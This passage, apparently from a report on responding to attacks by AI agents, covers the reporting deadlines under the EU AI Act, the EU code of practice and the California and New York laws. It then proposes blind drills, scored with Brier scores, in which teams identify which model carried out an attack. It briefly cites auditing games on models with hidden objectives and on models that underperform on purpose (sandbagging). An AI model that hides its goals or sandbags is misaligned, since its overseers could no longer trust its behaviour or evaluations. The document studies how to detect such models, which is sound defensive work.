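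These powers are unlikely to help a victim quickly. They exist to enforce the AI Act, and the AI Office may use the information it collects only for that purpose. Even when a national authority asks it to assess a suspected breach, the office has up to four months to say whether it will act. The order to retain data may be the most useful power, since it could preserve evidence while other investigators seek access. A victim that needs a provider's records sooner will generally need the provider's consent or a legal order obtained through the police or the courts.

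### Reporting deadlines

Reporting deadlines affect the protocol because several fall before responders can know much about the system. The playbook's deadlines come from Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. They start when the company becomes aware of the incident, so responders should record that time. The table also includes the EU's code of practice and the California and New York state laws, as enacted.

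| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements, 10 days for a death, 15 days for other serious incidents | In application, but probably with little effect yet |
| EU code of practice | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models that have signed it | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Voluntary commitment in effect |
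| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The Digital Omnibus did not formally postpone Article 73, which applies from August 2026 according to the European Commission's draft guidance. But it did postpone the rules that define high-risk systems and set out most of their requirements. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of regulated products.

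Because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, it probably has little practical effect until those dates. This is an inference from how the articles fit together, so a company whose system might qualify should get legal advice before ignoring the deadlines. Even after 2027, the Act will generally not apply to high-risk systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. The reporting guidance may also change, since Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists it as a draft.

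The Omnibus also changed where some reports go. Providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision must report to that office, which then informs the national authority. A team using a playbook printed in June 2026 could therefore report to the wrong regulator and misjudge which deadlines matter. Someone should check the reporting instructions in any protocol every few months.

Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, so a company can submit its first-day assessment and correct it later. The same assessment is also the natural basis for a 72-hour report under New York's law. All these reports go to authorities, and none of the rules gives a victim a quick way to find out whose model attacked it.

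### Blind drills

Nobody will know whether such a protocol works until teams try it on systems whose identity they do not know. Existing exercises can reveal confusion about who is in charge, but they cannot measure whether a team would identify a model correctly. In-Q-Tel runs 60-minute role-playing sessions in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system, and SANS asks whether teams have rehearsed two serious incidents in the same week.

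Researchers' auditing games are the closest things to a blind drill. In the game by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. That result is encouraging, but with only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. In the sandbagging game, investigators could not reliably tell the underperforming models from the honest ones. Both games tested only one part of the problem, because the teams did not also have to work out where a model came from, estimate its abilities and advise on containment during an ongoing attack.

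In a full drill, organisers would first choose a system and keep its identity secret. They could record the correct answers in a sealed file and publish its hash, so that nobody could change them later without being detected. The team would then receive the access a real responder would have. For trace-only drills, organisers could run an agent against a dummy network and hand over only the victim's logs.

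The set of systems should include:

- known models in unfamiliar harnesses
- models that organisers have fine-tuned, merged or compressed
- models missing from the team's reference library
- human intruders and ordinary scripts, so that "an AI agent" is not always the right answer.

Organisers can easily test a team on models missing from its library. The team can freeze the library on a certain date, and organisers can use models released afterwards. LeaFBench's 149 model versions and AuditBench's 56 altered models could supply practice cases with little effort. For scored drills, organisers should alter models in new ways, because teams may have studied the published ones.

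Organisers should score accuracy separately for the developer, the model family and the exact version. If the model is missing from the library, "unlisted" is the correct answer. Organisers should also compare the team's first-day capability estimates with the results of a full evaluation, and count how often the team would have accused the wrong developer.

Accuracy alone would reward a team that guesses confidently. The Brier score measures whether stated probabilities deserve trust. For each drill it is

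Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the probability the team gave to hypothesis i, and oᵢ is 1 if that hypothesis was true and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. Suppose two teams give the same probabilities in each of ten drills, in which the truth is an open-weight derivative six times, an unlisted model three times and a known hosted model once.

| | Cautious team | Overconfident team |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a derivative | 0.60 | 0.95 |
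| Probability of an unlisted model | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Probability of a hosted model | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Drills in which its first choice was right | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Average Brier score | 0.54 | 0.75 |

Both teams have the same accuracy, but the cautious team's probabilities match how often each answer was true. A commander who acted on the other team's 95% would be wrong four times in ten. Neither team has shown much skill, since each gave the same answer every time. Organisers should therefore also check whether a team can beat a fixed forecast.

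To measure speed, organisers should collect the written assessments after one hour, one day and one week, and score each one, because a correct answer on the sixth day is of little use for a decision made on the first. They could also assign a loss to each possible action and compare the team's decisions with those of a team that disconnects everything.

Reliable scores need many drills. If a team is right in 16 of 20 drills, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Showing that a protocol leads to false accusations less than 5% of the time would take about 60 drills with no false accusations. Few organisations could run that many week-long exercises, so teams should use a common format and pool their results. Shorter drills on stored logs can provide most of the data, and an occasional full exercise can test the phone calls, the isolated environment and the handover between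 shifts.
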